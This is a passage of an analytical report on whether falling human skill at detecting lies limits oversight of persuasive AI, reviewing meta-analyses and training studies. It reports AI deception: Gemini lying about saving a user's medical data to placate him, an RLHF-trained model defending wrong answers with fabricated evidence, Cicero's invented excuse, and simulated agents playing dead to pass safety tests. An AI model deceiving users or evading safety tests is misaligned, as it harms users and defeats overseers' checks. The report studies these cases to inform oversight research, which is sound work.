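# Declining human skill at detecting deception as a limit on the oversight of persuasive AI

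## The argument and the terms it depends on

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of people using their own judgement to check, correct or stop AI systems. People who train, test or use a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, have to judge, among other things, whether it is being honest or misleading them. One argument is that people learn to make this judgement through practice, that they now practise less, and that oversight will weaken as models become more persuasive.

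A case from early 2026 shows what the judgement involves. Joe D., a retired software quality assurance engineer, was using Google's model Gemini 3 Flash to organise his health records. The profile covered his prescriptions and his conditions, including legal blindness, according to Practically Networked's *A User Says Google Gemini Lied About Saving His Medical Data*. He asked whether the system had stored the information for future conversations, and Gemini falsely answered that it had. When he challenged this, the model responded that it had made up the answer to "placate" him, according to Digital Watch's *Google's Gemini admitted lying to placate a user*, which cites an investigation by The Register.

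Joe D. therefore had to judge whether to believe that his data was safe, and then whether to believe the confession. The second judgement is harder than it looks, because a model generates its explanation from a conversation that by then includes the accusation. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) argues that such an explanation may be a rationale composed afterwards, which doesn't show what caused the earlier answer.

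### Five premises and two conclusions

The argument runs as follows.

1. Detecting deception is a skill that people acquire by practice.
2. Reliance on AI and reduced face-to-face contact remove that practice.
3. The skill therefore declines.
4. Human oversight of AI depends on the skill.
5. Models are growing more persuasive, so oversight needs more of the skill than before.

The closest published version of this argument is in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026). They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" when people supervise AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. They build on what Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation: the more an automated system does, the less practised and less informed its operator is when it fails. They add a feedback loop, in which a tired overseer approves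 an agent's plan quickly, the developer counts the approval as a success, and further training favours confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which make the next overseer even less careful.

The capacities that concern Mitchell and colleagues are critical thinking, vigilance, knowledge of the task and awareness of what the system is doing. Detecting deception draws on all of these but is a distinct skill, and their argument does not involve face-to-face contact. Their evidence bears on premises 2 and 3 only by analogy. They also answer the objection that the effects are modest and that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply, in part, that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions while a long plan is already running. That seems right, but it shows only that the overseer's task has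 become harder, not that the overseer has become worse at it.

People who discuss this subject easily confuse two conclusions. The strong conclusion is that the decline in skill is what limits oversight. If it is true, people with undiminished skill would oversee today's models appreciably better than people do now, and restoring practice would be the natural remedy. The weak conclusion is that human judgement limits oversight whether or not it is declining. The strong conclusion needs premises 1 to 4 and a large decline, while the weak one needs only premise 4 and a skill that is poor to begin with. If unaided people sort lies from truths correctly only about 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, that supports the weak conclusion but counts against the strong one, because a skill that was barely better than guessing cannot decline much.

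Premise 3 is a claim about deskilling, the lasting loss of an ability through disuse. Deskilling does not cover people who never learned to detect deception, or people who still can but make less effort when an AI is at hand. The second case is a form of cognitive offloading, the use of an external tool for mental work one would otherwise do oneself. Premise 4 assumes, without stating it, that a skill learned on people works on models. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. For human communication, the paper accepts Mercier's 2020 argument that people are hard to deceive, because fluent, confident speakers put their reputations at risk, and those reputations suffer over time if events do not justify the confidence. A model's fluency carries no such risk. The paper also treats readers' vigilance as partly learned, but readers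 can learn the wrong cues. A reader who has come to equate science with technical vocabulary will trust jargon, which a model can easily produce.

### What counts as deception

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. A person can deceive without making a false statement, by staying silent, by packing a bag as if for a holiday, or by a palter, which is a true statement chosen because it implies something false. The definition requires intent in order to exclude accidents. Suppose Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Most philosophers would say she misled him but did not deceive him. Chisholm and Feehan (1977)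 allowed deception without intent, so by their definition she deceived him.

The choice between these definitions matters for AI because of how developers train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called raters compare or grade a model's answers. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, then adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. The score tracks what raters approve of, which is only a stand-in for what is true.

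In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) applied RLHF to Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, on questions about long reading passages. When they used a reward model trained on the general preferences of chatbot users, human evaluators' approval of the answers rose by 9.4 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. The model had learned to defend wrong answers with cherry-picked or fabricated evidence, though nobody had instructed it to mislead. The case is an excellent test of definitions, even though Llama-2-7B is far weaker than the models of late 2026 and the evaluators were judging whether answers were correct rather than trying to detect deception.

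Under the traditional definition, that model deceived someone only if it intended to, and the experiment did not set out to establish intention. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by defining deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, without requiring that the system literally have beliefs or goals. By this definition the model did deceive, since training towards approval explains the pattern. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), draws on the study of signalling to reach a similar position, in which a signal is deceptive if it leads the receiver to a false belief and to an action that benefits the sender.

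Shkolnikov objects that a definition of this kind is too coarse for anyone who wants to know what happens inside the model. He imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to announce that it will trade on insider information, and another to decide whether to admit this to the user. A quarter of the time the system appears deceitful, but nothing in it selected the false report for its effect on anybody. That would still be true if the coins were weighted to make this result more frequent. The example is a reason not to label a system deceitful from its outputs alone. It is a weaker objection to Park and colleagues' definition, which depends on whether the system has been optimising for something other than truth, because the coins don't optimise for anything.

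A trained habit of misleading differs from a plan to mislead. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) illustrates the difference with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may just have learned that whining opens doors. One test is to see what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical. It is probably following a habit if it carries on regardless, but it may be tracking what the owner believes if it changes its approach. The paper uses the term "strategic deception" only for systematic attempts to cause a false belief to accomplish something. Developers can measure a habit such as flattery and train it away, but a model that deceives strategically, and knows it is being tested, might work to defeat the measurement.

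In this report, deception means causing someone to hold a false belief in pursuit of a goal, whether by false statements, omission or misleading emphasis. The goal can be an outcome that training rewarded, such as a rater's approval, and need not be a conscious aim. This broader definition is useful for oversight because a trained habit can mislead people whether or not the model plans to. The report uses "strategic deception" when a claim depends on the model planning to mislead.

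Persuasion is broader still. It means influencing a belief or an action, whether by sound reasons or by manipulation, and whether towards truth or falsehood. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) treats deception as a special case of manipulative persuasion in which the model tries to instil a false belief. In its study of 120 people, Gemini 3 Flash had a hidden goal in some conversations, such as getting the weaker of two job candidates hired. Where participants had no second model to warn them, their final choice matched the hidden goal 65.4% of the time. This figure measures persuasion, but not how many participants suspected the model. It also covers only one model, so it cannot show that models are growing more persuasive, which premise 5 requires.

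### Three abilities that resemble deception detection

Deception detection is judging whether a speaker or a model is deceiving. Researchers have often measured something close to it.

Spotting errors is one such ability. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) covers a viral video in which ChatGPT miscounts the letter e in a word and then insists on its answer. Anyone can check that answer by counting, without judging whether the model is honest. Studies of users also blur the distinction between error and deception. *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 220 people, in which the "deceptive" ChatGPT output that respondents most often reported was oversimplified information (53.64%), followed by outdated information (42.27%). The paper uses "banal deception" for false or misleading output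 that needs no motive. Most of what the respondents reported would count as error under the definition above.

Judging fake news is another separate task. Participants in the experiment reported in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) had to tell fake news content from real. Readers can do that from background knowledge, without forming any opinion of the writer, and the writer of a false story may sincerely believe it.

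Recognising machine-written text is a separate skill from detecting deception. A teacher who suspects that a chatbot wrote a pupil's essay is asking who wrote it, and every sentence in the essay may be true. The two skills occasionally overlap, when the lie is about authorship. Park and colleagues recount that Cicero, Meta's system for playing the board game *Diplomacy*, once explained a ten-minute outage to a human player by claiming to have been on the phone with a girlfriend. A player who recognised that Cicero was a machine would have known that the claim was false.

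### How to score a judge

Suppose a judge reads 100 statements, 50 of which are lies. The base rate, the share of statements that are deceptive, is 50%. The judge catches 20 of the lies, believes the other 30, and wrongly doubts 10 of the honest statements. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right, which here is 60% (20 lies and 40 honest statements). The judge has called 70 statements honest when only 50 are. This is truth bias, the tendency to judge statements honest more often than the evidence warrants.

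Sensitivity is how well the judge separates lies from truths, apart from any lean. A standard measure, written d′, takes the share of lies caught and the share of truths doubted, converts each into units of the normal curve (the function z), and subtracts:

d′ = z(0.40) − z(0.20) = −0.25 + 0.84 = 0.59

A judge who cannot tell lies from truths scores zero. A suspicious judge might catch 40 of the 50 lies but also doubt 30 of the 50 truths. That judge's score is z(0.80) − z(0.60), which is again 0.59. The two judges who score 0.59 are equally good at telling lies from truths and differ only in how readily they suspect a lie. If the base rate of lies falls to 10% and both go on judging as before, their accuracy will no longer be the same.

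| Judge | Lies among 100 statements | Lies caught | Truths doubted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 50 | 20 | 10 | 60% |
| Suspicious | 50 | 40 | 30 | 60% |
| Trusting | 10 | 4 | 18 | 76% |
| Suspicious | 10 | 8 | 54 | 44% |
| Believes everything | 10 | 0 | 0 | 90% |

The judge who believes everything has the best accuracy in the table but no sensitivity. When lies are rare, even the trusting judge's accusations are mostly wrong, 18 out of 22. Premise 3 is a claim about sensitivity, so a fall in accuracy is weak evidence for it unless the researchers also report the base rate and the judges' lean. The term "false positive" can also confuse, because Wen and colleagues use it when an evaluator accepts a wrong answer, which corresponds to believing a lie in this example.

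### Who does the judging

Raters judge single answers or pairs of answers, usually for quality or correctness, and often quickly. Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators three minutes for a question on a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and ten minutes for a computer program. Red-teamers probe a model for dangerous or dishonest behaviour, usually before release. They choose their own questions and can repeat them, but they must also judge whether good behaviour under test will last. Park and colleagues cite simulated agents that learned to play dead during safety tests designed to detect fast replicators. Ordinary users judge the answers they need, often on subjects they cannot check. Joe D., for example, could not look inside Google's storage. Users of AI agents also approve actions, which, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, blurs the line between user and overseer.

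The law has begun to assume that such judges can oversee AI. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. The article does not mention deception, and it does not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that other EU rules already regulate. The original date for the Annex III systems was 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

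## How well people detect lies without help

The usual estimate of how well people detect lies comes from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), a meta-analysis that statistically pooled results from 206 documents dated between 1941 and 2005. The 24,483 people who judged whether someone was lying were right 54% of the time. All of this research predates chatbots, so it shows how people performed before reliance on AI could have weakened their skill.

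### Four points above chance

In a typical experiment, 41people each judged 16 strangers from recordings about 52 seconds long. Most of the judges were students, and usually half of the statements were lies. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judges were trained, used aids such as a polygraph, or already knew the speakers. Their 54% accuracy figure therefore applies to passive detection, in which the judge watches, listens or reads, and then decides immediately.

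Judges correctly classified 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. They believed more than half of the lies they heard, which is the truth bias at work. Sensitivity follows from the share of lies caught (47%) and the share of truths doubted (39%):

d′ = z(0.47) − z(0.39) = −0.08 + 0.28 = 0.20

That is about a third of the 0.59 that the two imaginary judges scored in the earlier example. Bond and DePaulo calculated d′ for each of 207 groups of judges and got a mean of 0.24.

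Bond and DePaulo also report a figure, d, of about 0.40, which is easily mistaken for a more generous estimate of the same ability. Judges called 61% of truths honest and 53% of lies honest, a gap of 8 points. To obtain d, Bond and DePaulo divided gaps like this one by a standard deviation, usually the spread of scores from one judge to the next. If that spread is 20 points, d is 8/20, or 0.40. If every judge assessed four times as many statements, luck would affect the scores less, the spread might fall to 10 points, and d would double to 0.80, although nobody had become any better at telling lies from truths. They could therefore rank the ability above about 60% of the effects that social psychologists study and also describe it as slightly better than flipping a coin.

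Accuracy varied little between studies, with a standard deviation of only 4.5 percentage points once Bond and DePaulo allowed for sampling error. The best group of judges averaged 73% and the worst 31%, but such extremes came from small studies. Groups that caught more lies also tended to doubt more truths, so they differed mainly in how suspicious they were.

Accuracy depended somewhat on what the judges could perceive. People who saw a speaker without sound were right about 50.5% of the time, against 54% for those who could both see and hear. People who read a transcript did about as well as people who heard the speaker. Judges who have only text, as most chatbot users do, apparently lose little by not seeing a face.

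### Professionals, individuals and "truth wizards"

Bond and DePaulo found 20 comparisons in which professionals, including police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors, judged the same statements as other people and did no better. Aamodt and Custer (2006) reached the same result in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, which covered 108 studies of 16,537 people. They also found that accuracy was not significantly related to age, education, experience or confidence. If people learned to detect lies by practice, those who judge honesty for a living should be better at it, so these results count against premise 1. They are not decisive, because police officers seldom find out which of their judgments were wrong and so may have had a great deal of exposure without much useful practice.

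People barely differ in how well they detect lies. In *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, Law, Jackson and colleagues (2018) summarise a second meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo, from 2008, on whether judges who do well on some statements also do well on others. The consistency of judges' accuracy was 0.13, when researchers usually want about 0.70. The consistency of speakers' credibility, meaning how often judges believed them whether or not they were lying, was 0.75. The outcome of an encounter therefore depends more on who is speaking than on who is judging.

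Law and colleagues suspected that the content of speech might be hiding real differences in judges' ability. They had 126 English-speaking students judge whether people speaking German were lying, then gave a similar test to 117 native German speakers. Neither group showed stable differences in ability. This may be partly because a test on which nearly everyone scores close to chance cannot rank people well.

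Some evidence, however, suggests that detecting lies is a real ability that some people have more of. Wright, Berry and Bird (2013), in *Deceptively simple*, describe a game in which 51 adults took turns stating true or false opinions to their group, with £50 prizes for the most credible speaker and the most accurate judge. Better liars were also better at detecting lies, a correlation that would not be expected if accuracy were pure luck. But the sample was small, and the only replication Wright and colleagues could report was their own.

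O'Sullivan and Ekman reported in 2004 that they had found 29 "truth wizards", people with exceptional accuracy at detecting lies. Critics replied that chance could produce such scores, and a simple calculation supports them. On a test of ten statements, a judge whose true accuracy is 54% has about a 9% chance of getting at least eight right. If researchers screened 1,000 such judges, about 90 would look like experts, and about eight of those would pass a second test by luck.

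Retesting the apparent wizards can settle the matter. Gary Bond (not the Bond of Bond and DePaulo) did this in 2008, using videotaped statements by paroled felons. From a pool of 234 students and law-enforcement staff, two correctional officers scored above 80% in the first assessment and 90% in the second, without favouring either verdict. So a few people may be very good at detecting lies, but if they make up less than 1% of those tested, we can learn little from them about how much skill everyone else has to lose.

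### Are the judges at fault, or the cues?

People might detect lies badly because they pay attention to the wrong things, in which case better habits would help. Or liars might give away so little that nobody could do well by watching.

*Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) cites a survey of 58 countries, in 51 of which the most common belief about liars was that they avoid eye contact. This belief is false. A 2003 meta-analysis of 158 possible cues by DePaulo and colleagues found that most had little or no connection with lying. The table below shows six of the cues that *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research* (Levine, 2018) lists as having been studied at least ten times. The difference between liars and truth-tellers is in standard deviations, with a plus sign where liars show more of the behaviour. The last column, calculated from that difference, gives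 the accuracy of a judge who used only that cue, and used it perfectly, if lies and truths were equally common and the cue followed a normal curve of equal width for both.

| Cue | Studies | Difference (d) | Best accuracy from this cue alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of details | 24 | −0.30 | 56% |
| Vocal tension | 10 | +0.26 | 55% |
| Vocal pitch | 21 | +0.21 | 54% |
| Fidgeting | 14 | +0.16 | 53% |
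| Eye contact | 32 | +0.01 | 50% |
| Smiling | 27 | 0.00 | 50% |

A judge who heard pitch perfectly and used no other cue would only match the average person's accuracy. Even the small measured differences between liars and truth-tellers may be overestimates. Levine shows that the estimate for pitch fell from 2.26 in a 1981 meta-analysis to 0.21 in 2003, and that cues in general look weaker the more often researchers study them. *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2020) describes a simulation by Luke, which found that selective publication and small samples could have produced the existing literature even if every cue were useless. Vrij, Hartwig and Granhag are more hopeful about future work, but in *Reading lies* (2019) they too call the known nonverbal cues "faint and unreliable".

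Hartwig and Bond tested the two explanations against each other with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised to study judgements from uncertain evidence. The model has a speaker on one side, a judge on the other, and the cues in between. Each cue has a correlation with actual lying and another with the judge's verdict. Leaving out a remainder for anything the measured cues do not capture, the model breaks accuracy down like this:

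accuracy = (how well the cues predict lying) × (how well the cues predict the judge's verdicts) × (how closely the two predictions match)

Every term is a correlation. With invented values of 0.30, 0.80 and 0.90, accuracy is 0.22, close to the correlation of about 0.2 that Bond and DePaulo found between verdicts and the truth. Accuracy would rise only to 0.24 if the judge's use of cues matched reality perfectly, but to 0.43 if the cues were twice as informative.

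Hartwig and Bond found a very strong match between the cues that influence people's judgments and the cues that accompany lying. Speakers who give fewer details are slightly more likely to be lying (a correlation of −0.20 between detail and deception), and judges tend to disbelieve them (−0.37). Eye contact, which people say they rely on, was only weakly related to their verdicts (−0.15). People's intuitions are thus better than their stated theories, and Hartwig and Bond attribute low accuracy mainly to the weakness of the cues.

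Levine accepts that the cues are weak on average but thinks the average hides how much they vary between studies. Within a single study, the cues that researchers measure can together classify about 68% of statements correctly, but different cues work in different studies. In one of Levine's own experiments, three of four supposedly valid cues separated lies from truths in the opposite direction from the earlier research. Speakers also differed from one another far more than lies differed from truths. A formula fitted to one set of speakers will therefore overfit, picking up their peculiarities and failing on the next set. Similarly, a judge can learn from experience how particular liars behave and still be unable to tell when a stranger is lying. This is a more serious problem for premise 1 than weak cues alone.

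The cues in these studies are mostly features of behaviour. People can also consider how likely a statement is to be true, and they detect lies poorly partly because they do this too little. *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues* (Zheng, Rozenkrantz and Sharot, 2024) reports three online experiments with 102, 108 and 100 participants. In each round, a participant and another player saw the same seven cards, some red and some blue. A computer picked a card at random for each of them, and each reported the colour of their card. Blue beat red, so anyone with a red card could gain by lying. Participants then rated the other player's honesty and never learned whether they were right.

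The proportion of blue and red cards is a strong clue to whether a player is lying. Suppose players lie about half of their red draws and never about a blue one. If one card in seven is blue, three out of four reports of "blue" are lies, but if six in seven are blue, only one in 13 is. Participants did use this information. Their average d′ was 0.94, 0.83 and 0.77 in the three experiments, while a statistical model that weighted the available cues to fit the truth did much better, at 1.44, 1.56 and 1.70. People gave the improbability of the reported colour between half and two-thirds as much weight as the model did, although in the first experiment the margins of error overlapped slightly.

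Participants were also more suspicious in rounds where they had lied themselves, although their own lying was no evidence about the other player. When Zheng and colleagues raised a participant's own stakes from £0.01 to £5 a round, the participant lied more and trusted others less, even though the others lied as often as before. Zheng and colleagues attribute poor detection partly to this projection, but their evidence for that is weaker than their evidence for the neglect of probabilities, because participants who projected more were not measurably worse at telling lies from truths.

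### Why people believe by default, and what happens when lies are rare

Under Levine's truth-default theory, people who are bad at spotting lies might still be right to trust others. The theory holds that people ordinarily believe what they are told without considering whether it is a lie, and become suspicious only when something prompts them to. This habit serves them well because most of what they hear is honest, though they miss the occasional lie. According to Levine, liars and honest speakers want much the same things, and people lie when the truth won't get them what they want. A speaker's manner therefore reveals little about whether they are lying, and a judge should consider what the speaker says, the context and what the speaker has to gain.

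Experiments probably understate how readily people assume that others are honest. Bond and DePaulo point out that researchers make participants consider whether each statement is a lie, which people rarely do in ordinary conversation. Even so, judges who were talking with the speaker called about 65% of statements honest, compared with about 55% for observers.

The default looks even more sensible when lies are rare. Suppose a judge with Bond and DePaulo's average rates hears 1,000 statements, 50 of which are lies.

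- The judge catches 47% of the 50 lies, or about 24, and believes the other 26 or so.
- The judge doubts 39% of the 950 truths, or about 370, and believes the other 580 or so.

When 5% of statements are lies, the judge's accuracy is about 60%, higher than 54%, but only 24 of about 394 accusations are right, or 6%. An accusation therefore raises the chance that a statement is a lie from 5% to only 6%, and a verdict of "honest" lowers it to about 4.4%.

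The example assumes that the judge catches the same share of lies and doubts the same share of truths however rare lies are. Bond and DePaulo make the same assumption when they estimate that accuracy would be about 60% in a setting with almost no lies and 48% in one with almost no truths. They doubt that it holds in real life, because people have some idea of where to expect lies and liars prefer settings where people are trusting. A judge who knew that lies were rare would presumably accuse fewer people. Suppose his sensitivity stays at 0.20 but he doubts only 5% of truths. He then catches about 7% of the lies, or four of the 50, and wrongly doubts about 48 honest statements. His accuracy rises to 91% because he doubts fewer truths, but about 93% of his accusations are still wrong.

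### How much skill is there to lose?

These results support an objection to premise 3, the claim that the skill is declining. Passive detection was only four points above chance before the supposed decline began. If people had since lost that entire advantage, accuracy on an even mix of lies and truths would have fallen from 54% to 50%. In the example of 1,000 statements, the share of accusations that are right would have fallen from 6% to 5%. Restoring the skill completely would only reverse these drops, so the strong conclusion, that decline is what limits oversight, can't be right for this kind of detection.

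A smaller decline would be hard to detect. If each judge assessed 16 statements, researchers would need about 600 judges in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 54% to 52%. The typical study had 41 judges. Most of these experiments would have missed such a decline, so claims to have noticed it in everyday life are doubtful.

Critics usually object that the experiments measure the wrong thing, because participants lie on instruction, face little consequence if they fail, and rarely talk with the judges. Wright and colleagues reply that people in ordinary life cannot always choose when to lie either, since a job or family role may demand it. Critics also object that the experimenter's approval spares liars guilt and fear of punishment, but Wright and colleagues cite an experiment by Feeley in which judges were no more accurate with unapproved lies. Wright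 and colleagues take the lack of interaction more seriously, since only 9% of the studies in Bond and DePaulo's collection had any real exchange between speaker and judge. In studies that compared the two situations directly, however, people who talked with the speaker were not significantly more accurate than onlookers.

People do not seem to detect lies much better when the liar has more at stake. Brennen and Magnussen cite studies in which people watched police interviews with suspects whose guilt was later confirmed, or televised appeals by victims' relatives, some of whom turned out to be the killers. The viewers' accuracy generally stayed close to chance.

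The complaint about missing context is harder to dismiss, and Bond and DePaulo raise it themselves. People say they usually discovered a lie through physical evidence or what somebody else told them, often days, weeks or months later, and rarely through the liar's behaviour at the time. Judges in a laboratory have neither these sources nor the extra time. Aamodt and Custer add that people outside the laboratory notice when a story makes no sense or contradicts an earlier one. Incentives matter too, and are the subject of *Overlooking the Obvious* (Bond, Howard and colleagues, 2013). The police interviews and televised appeals do not resolve the complaint about context, because the people watching them still had only a recording of a stranger.

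Memories of catching lies are weak evidence of skill, because people can't recall the lies that fooled them. The card game is better evidence. Its participants, who could reason from a motive and a set of probabilities, had a d′ of roughly 0.8 to 0.9, about four times the figure for passive detection. If half the statements were lies, a judge with a d′ of 0.85 and no bias toward judging statements true or false would be right about 66% of the time. That is 16 percentage points above chance, so this skill has room to decline substantially.

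So the reply succeeds, but it changes what premise 3 is about. The ability people could lose consists of knowing what is likely, seeing what a speaker stands to gain, remembering what was said before, and taking the trouble to check. Little of that depends on seeing faces, so the claim that less face-to-face contact erodes this ability needs separate evidence. Reliance on AI is a more plausible threat, because people can hand this kind of thinking over to a model. Each participant played the card game only once, though, so it can't show whether anyone's ability has changed.

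## How people learn to detect deception

According to premise 1, people learn to detect deception through practice. If so, children should improve as they grow, experienced adults should outperform inexperienced ones, and training should help. Children do improve, but adults with more experience mostly do no better than others, and whether training helps depends on what it teaches.

### What children work out for themselves

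Children begin to discount unreliable informants before they start school. Koenig and Harris reported in 2005 that four-year-olds who heard one adult name familiar objects correctly and another name them wrongly preferred to learn new words from the accurate one. This shows distrust of error rather than of lying, which Mascaro and Sperber studied in 2009. They found that three-year-olds preferred to believe a kind speaker over a mean one, but that children were about four before they understood that a known liar's statements would be false. At about the same age, children began to use a speaker's intention to deceive to tell a lie from a mistake, and they kept improving at this through ages four and five.

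Children also notice when a story is implausible. *Who Peeked?*, a study of how children explain improbable success, found that they could infer that someone had cheated by peeking. It also describes an earlier experiment in which children judged that a girl was lying when she told her mother that a ghost from a picture book had broken a glass. Those children may not have been weighing probabilities, since they only needed to know that ghosts can't break glasses. Even so, children start early on the kind of reasoning that adults underused in Zheng and colleagues' card game.

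In 2010 Sperber and colleagues coined the term "epistemic vigilance" for the mental abilities that protect people from being misinformed by others. People use some of these abilities to judge whether a speaker is competent and means well, and others to compare the claim with what they already believe. Untrained small children show a basic tendency to do both, so it probably doesn't depend on much practice. But a four-year-old who can be wary of a liar doesn't know enough to be wary of a pension scheme, because vigilance also relies on information that people have to learn, such as who has been reliable, what usually happens, and what a particular kind of speaker stands to gain.

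### Why everyday life is a poor teacher

Practice improves a skill when people find out how well they did, but with lies they usually find out too late or not at all. In 2002 Park and colleagues asked students to recall a lie they had detected and explain how they had discovered it. *In their own words* (Junger, Koning and colleagues, 2023) summarises the results. The students discovered 32% of the lies through information from other people, 18% through physical evidence and 8% through an unprompted confession, and many of the rest through some combination. They detected only 14.9% of the lies as they were told. They discovered about 60% after more than a day, and about 40% after more than a week. By then a listener has probably forgotten how the speaker looked and sounded, so the discovery teaches little about what to watch for next time.

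People get no feedback from lies they never discover, and they seldom find out that they doubted someone honest. In the earlier example of 1,000 statements, the judge believed 26 lies and doubted 370 truths. If one in five of the believed lies later comes out, he learns of about five occasions when he was too trusting. He learns of almost none of the 370 occasions when he was too suspicious, because an honest person's denial sounds much like a liar's. This feedback would make him more suspicious, although nearly all his mistakes came from doubting true statements.

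Training and experience in jobs such as policing may make people readier to call a statement a lie without making them better at telling lies from truths. Meissner and Kassin concluded this in 2002, but from only a handful of comparisons, and other researchers have not found the same bias. Adults who deal with children gain little from what should be plenty of exposure to unskilled liars. According to Palo Alto University's *(In)Accuracy of Adults’ Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance*, adults correctly classified 63.8% of children's true statements and 47.5% of their lies. The adults' d′ was 0.29, close to the average for judgements of adults. Professionals such as teachers and social workers did slightly better than laypeople.

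The lies people encounter also come from an unrepresentative group, since, as Levine points out, most people lie infrequently and a few prolific liars tell most of the lies. Someone who has learned from a dishonest colleague has therefore learned mainly about that colleague, and signs that reveal one speaker's lies often fail with other speakers.

Experience does not even correct people's beliefs about how to detect lies. Sánchez and Masip (2020), in *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?*, asked 70 students how lies can be detected, and then how they had detected lies in their own lives. Among the 26 who described a particular lie, 73% mentioned evidence, a confession or other non-behavioural information. Only 19% of the same students had mentioned such information when giving their general beliefs. But 81% also mentioned the liar's behaviour, and behavioural cues outnumbered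 the others, contrary to earlier studies of this type. These are memories, and someone who has found evidence of a lie may well go on to remember the liar seeming nervous. Park and colleagues' results suggest that people discover lies almost entirely through evidence, but this study still makes that less certain.

### What training changes

Training can give people prompt, accurate feedback that they do not get in everyday life. Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016), in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?*, pooled 30 studies that compared trained judges with an untrained group. Training raised overall accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations. In the 11 studies that reported lies and truths separately, it raised accuracy on lies by 0.42 standard deviations and on truths by 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero.

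The standard deviation here is the spread of scores between judges. These judges assessed about 20 statements each, and on a test of that length luck alone spreads the scores of equally able people by about 11 percentage points:

√(0.54 × 0.46 / 20) ≈ 0.11

Judges barely differ in ability, so luck accounts for most of the spread in their scores. A training effect of 0.33 standard deviations then raises the average judge's accuracy by about 4 percentage points (0.33 × 11), from 54% to 58%. For a judge with no bias towards belief or suspicion, d′ rises from 0.20 to 0.40. Participants in the card game, who had no training, had a d′ about twice as high because they knew the odds and the other player's motive.

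The average hides large differences between kinds of training. The last column of this table uses the same conversion.

| What the judges received | Studies | Effect | Approximate gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on whether each verdict was right | 4 | 0.19 | 2 points |
| Instruction in nonverbal and vocal cues | 10 | 0.28 | 3 points |
| A combination of methods | 9 | 0.34 | 4 points |
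| Instruction in verbal content, such as detail and logical structure | 7 | 0.65 | 7 points |

Feedback has little effect, and the effect is indistinguishable from zero if one unusual study is left out. Hauch and colleagues suggest that judges who learn only that they were wrong still don't know what they should have noticed. Effects were much larger, from 0.49 to 1.50, in three studies that combined feedback with instruction in particular cues. Practice examples made no difference, with an effect of 0.34 for courses that included them and 0.35 for courses that didn't. This is a problem for premise 1, because knowing what to look for seems to help, and repetition seems to add little without that knowledge.

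Some of the apparent gains from training may not be gains in skill. Sham training, in which judges learned useless cues or received false feedback, had an effect of 0.15. This was not reliably above zero, but it was also not far below the effect of real instruction in nonverbal and vocal cues. Training can also make judges favour one verdict. Judges became better at recognising truths when they learned signs of truthfulness, but not when they learned signs of lying. Masip and colleagues showed in 2009 how this can happen without any improvement in skill. They taught people worthless signs of either lying or honesty, and the participants' verdicts shifted towards whichever they had learned to look for.

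An earlier meta-analysis by Driskell, from 2012, found a larger effect of 0.50 in 16 published studies. Hauch and colleagues object that Driskell counted some control groups more than once, but this can't explain the difference, because the effect was 0.54 when Driskell counted each study only once. The choice of studies is a better explanation, since Hauch and colleagues found 13 studies that Driskell had not included, and their average effect was only 0.08. Even in the larger collection, published studies had nearly twice the effect of unpublished ones (0.37 against 0.20), so the true benefit may be below 4 points.

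Later experiments have not supported the use of facial cues to detect deception. Micro-expressions are fleeting facial movements that supposedly reveal a concealed emotion. Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues (2019), in *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, randomly assigned 90 people to learn to recognise them, to take a bogus course or to have no training. The trained group did no better than the others, and overall accuracy was slightly below chance. Each person judged only five videos, so the experiment could have missed a gain of a few percentage points, but not one large enough to justify training airport staff.

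People can learn to recognise a cue without getting better at detecting lies. In *A comparison of the effectiveness of two types of deceit detection training*, Stanley and Webster (2019) gave 148 older adults training in facial cues, training in verbal cues or no training. Both trained groups got better at recognising the cues they had studied, but neither got better at detecting lies, and the group trained in facial cues got worse. The untrained group improved between the first and second tests, and Stanley and Webster suggest that older adults may benefit from practice alone. This improvement is one of the few results that support premise 1, although a single improvement in a control group could easily be chance.

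### Judging the account instead of the speaker

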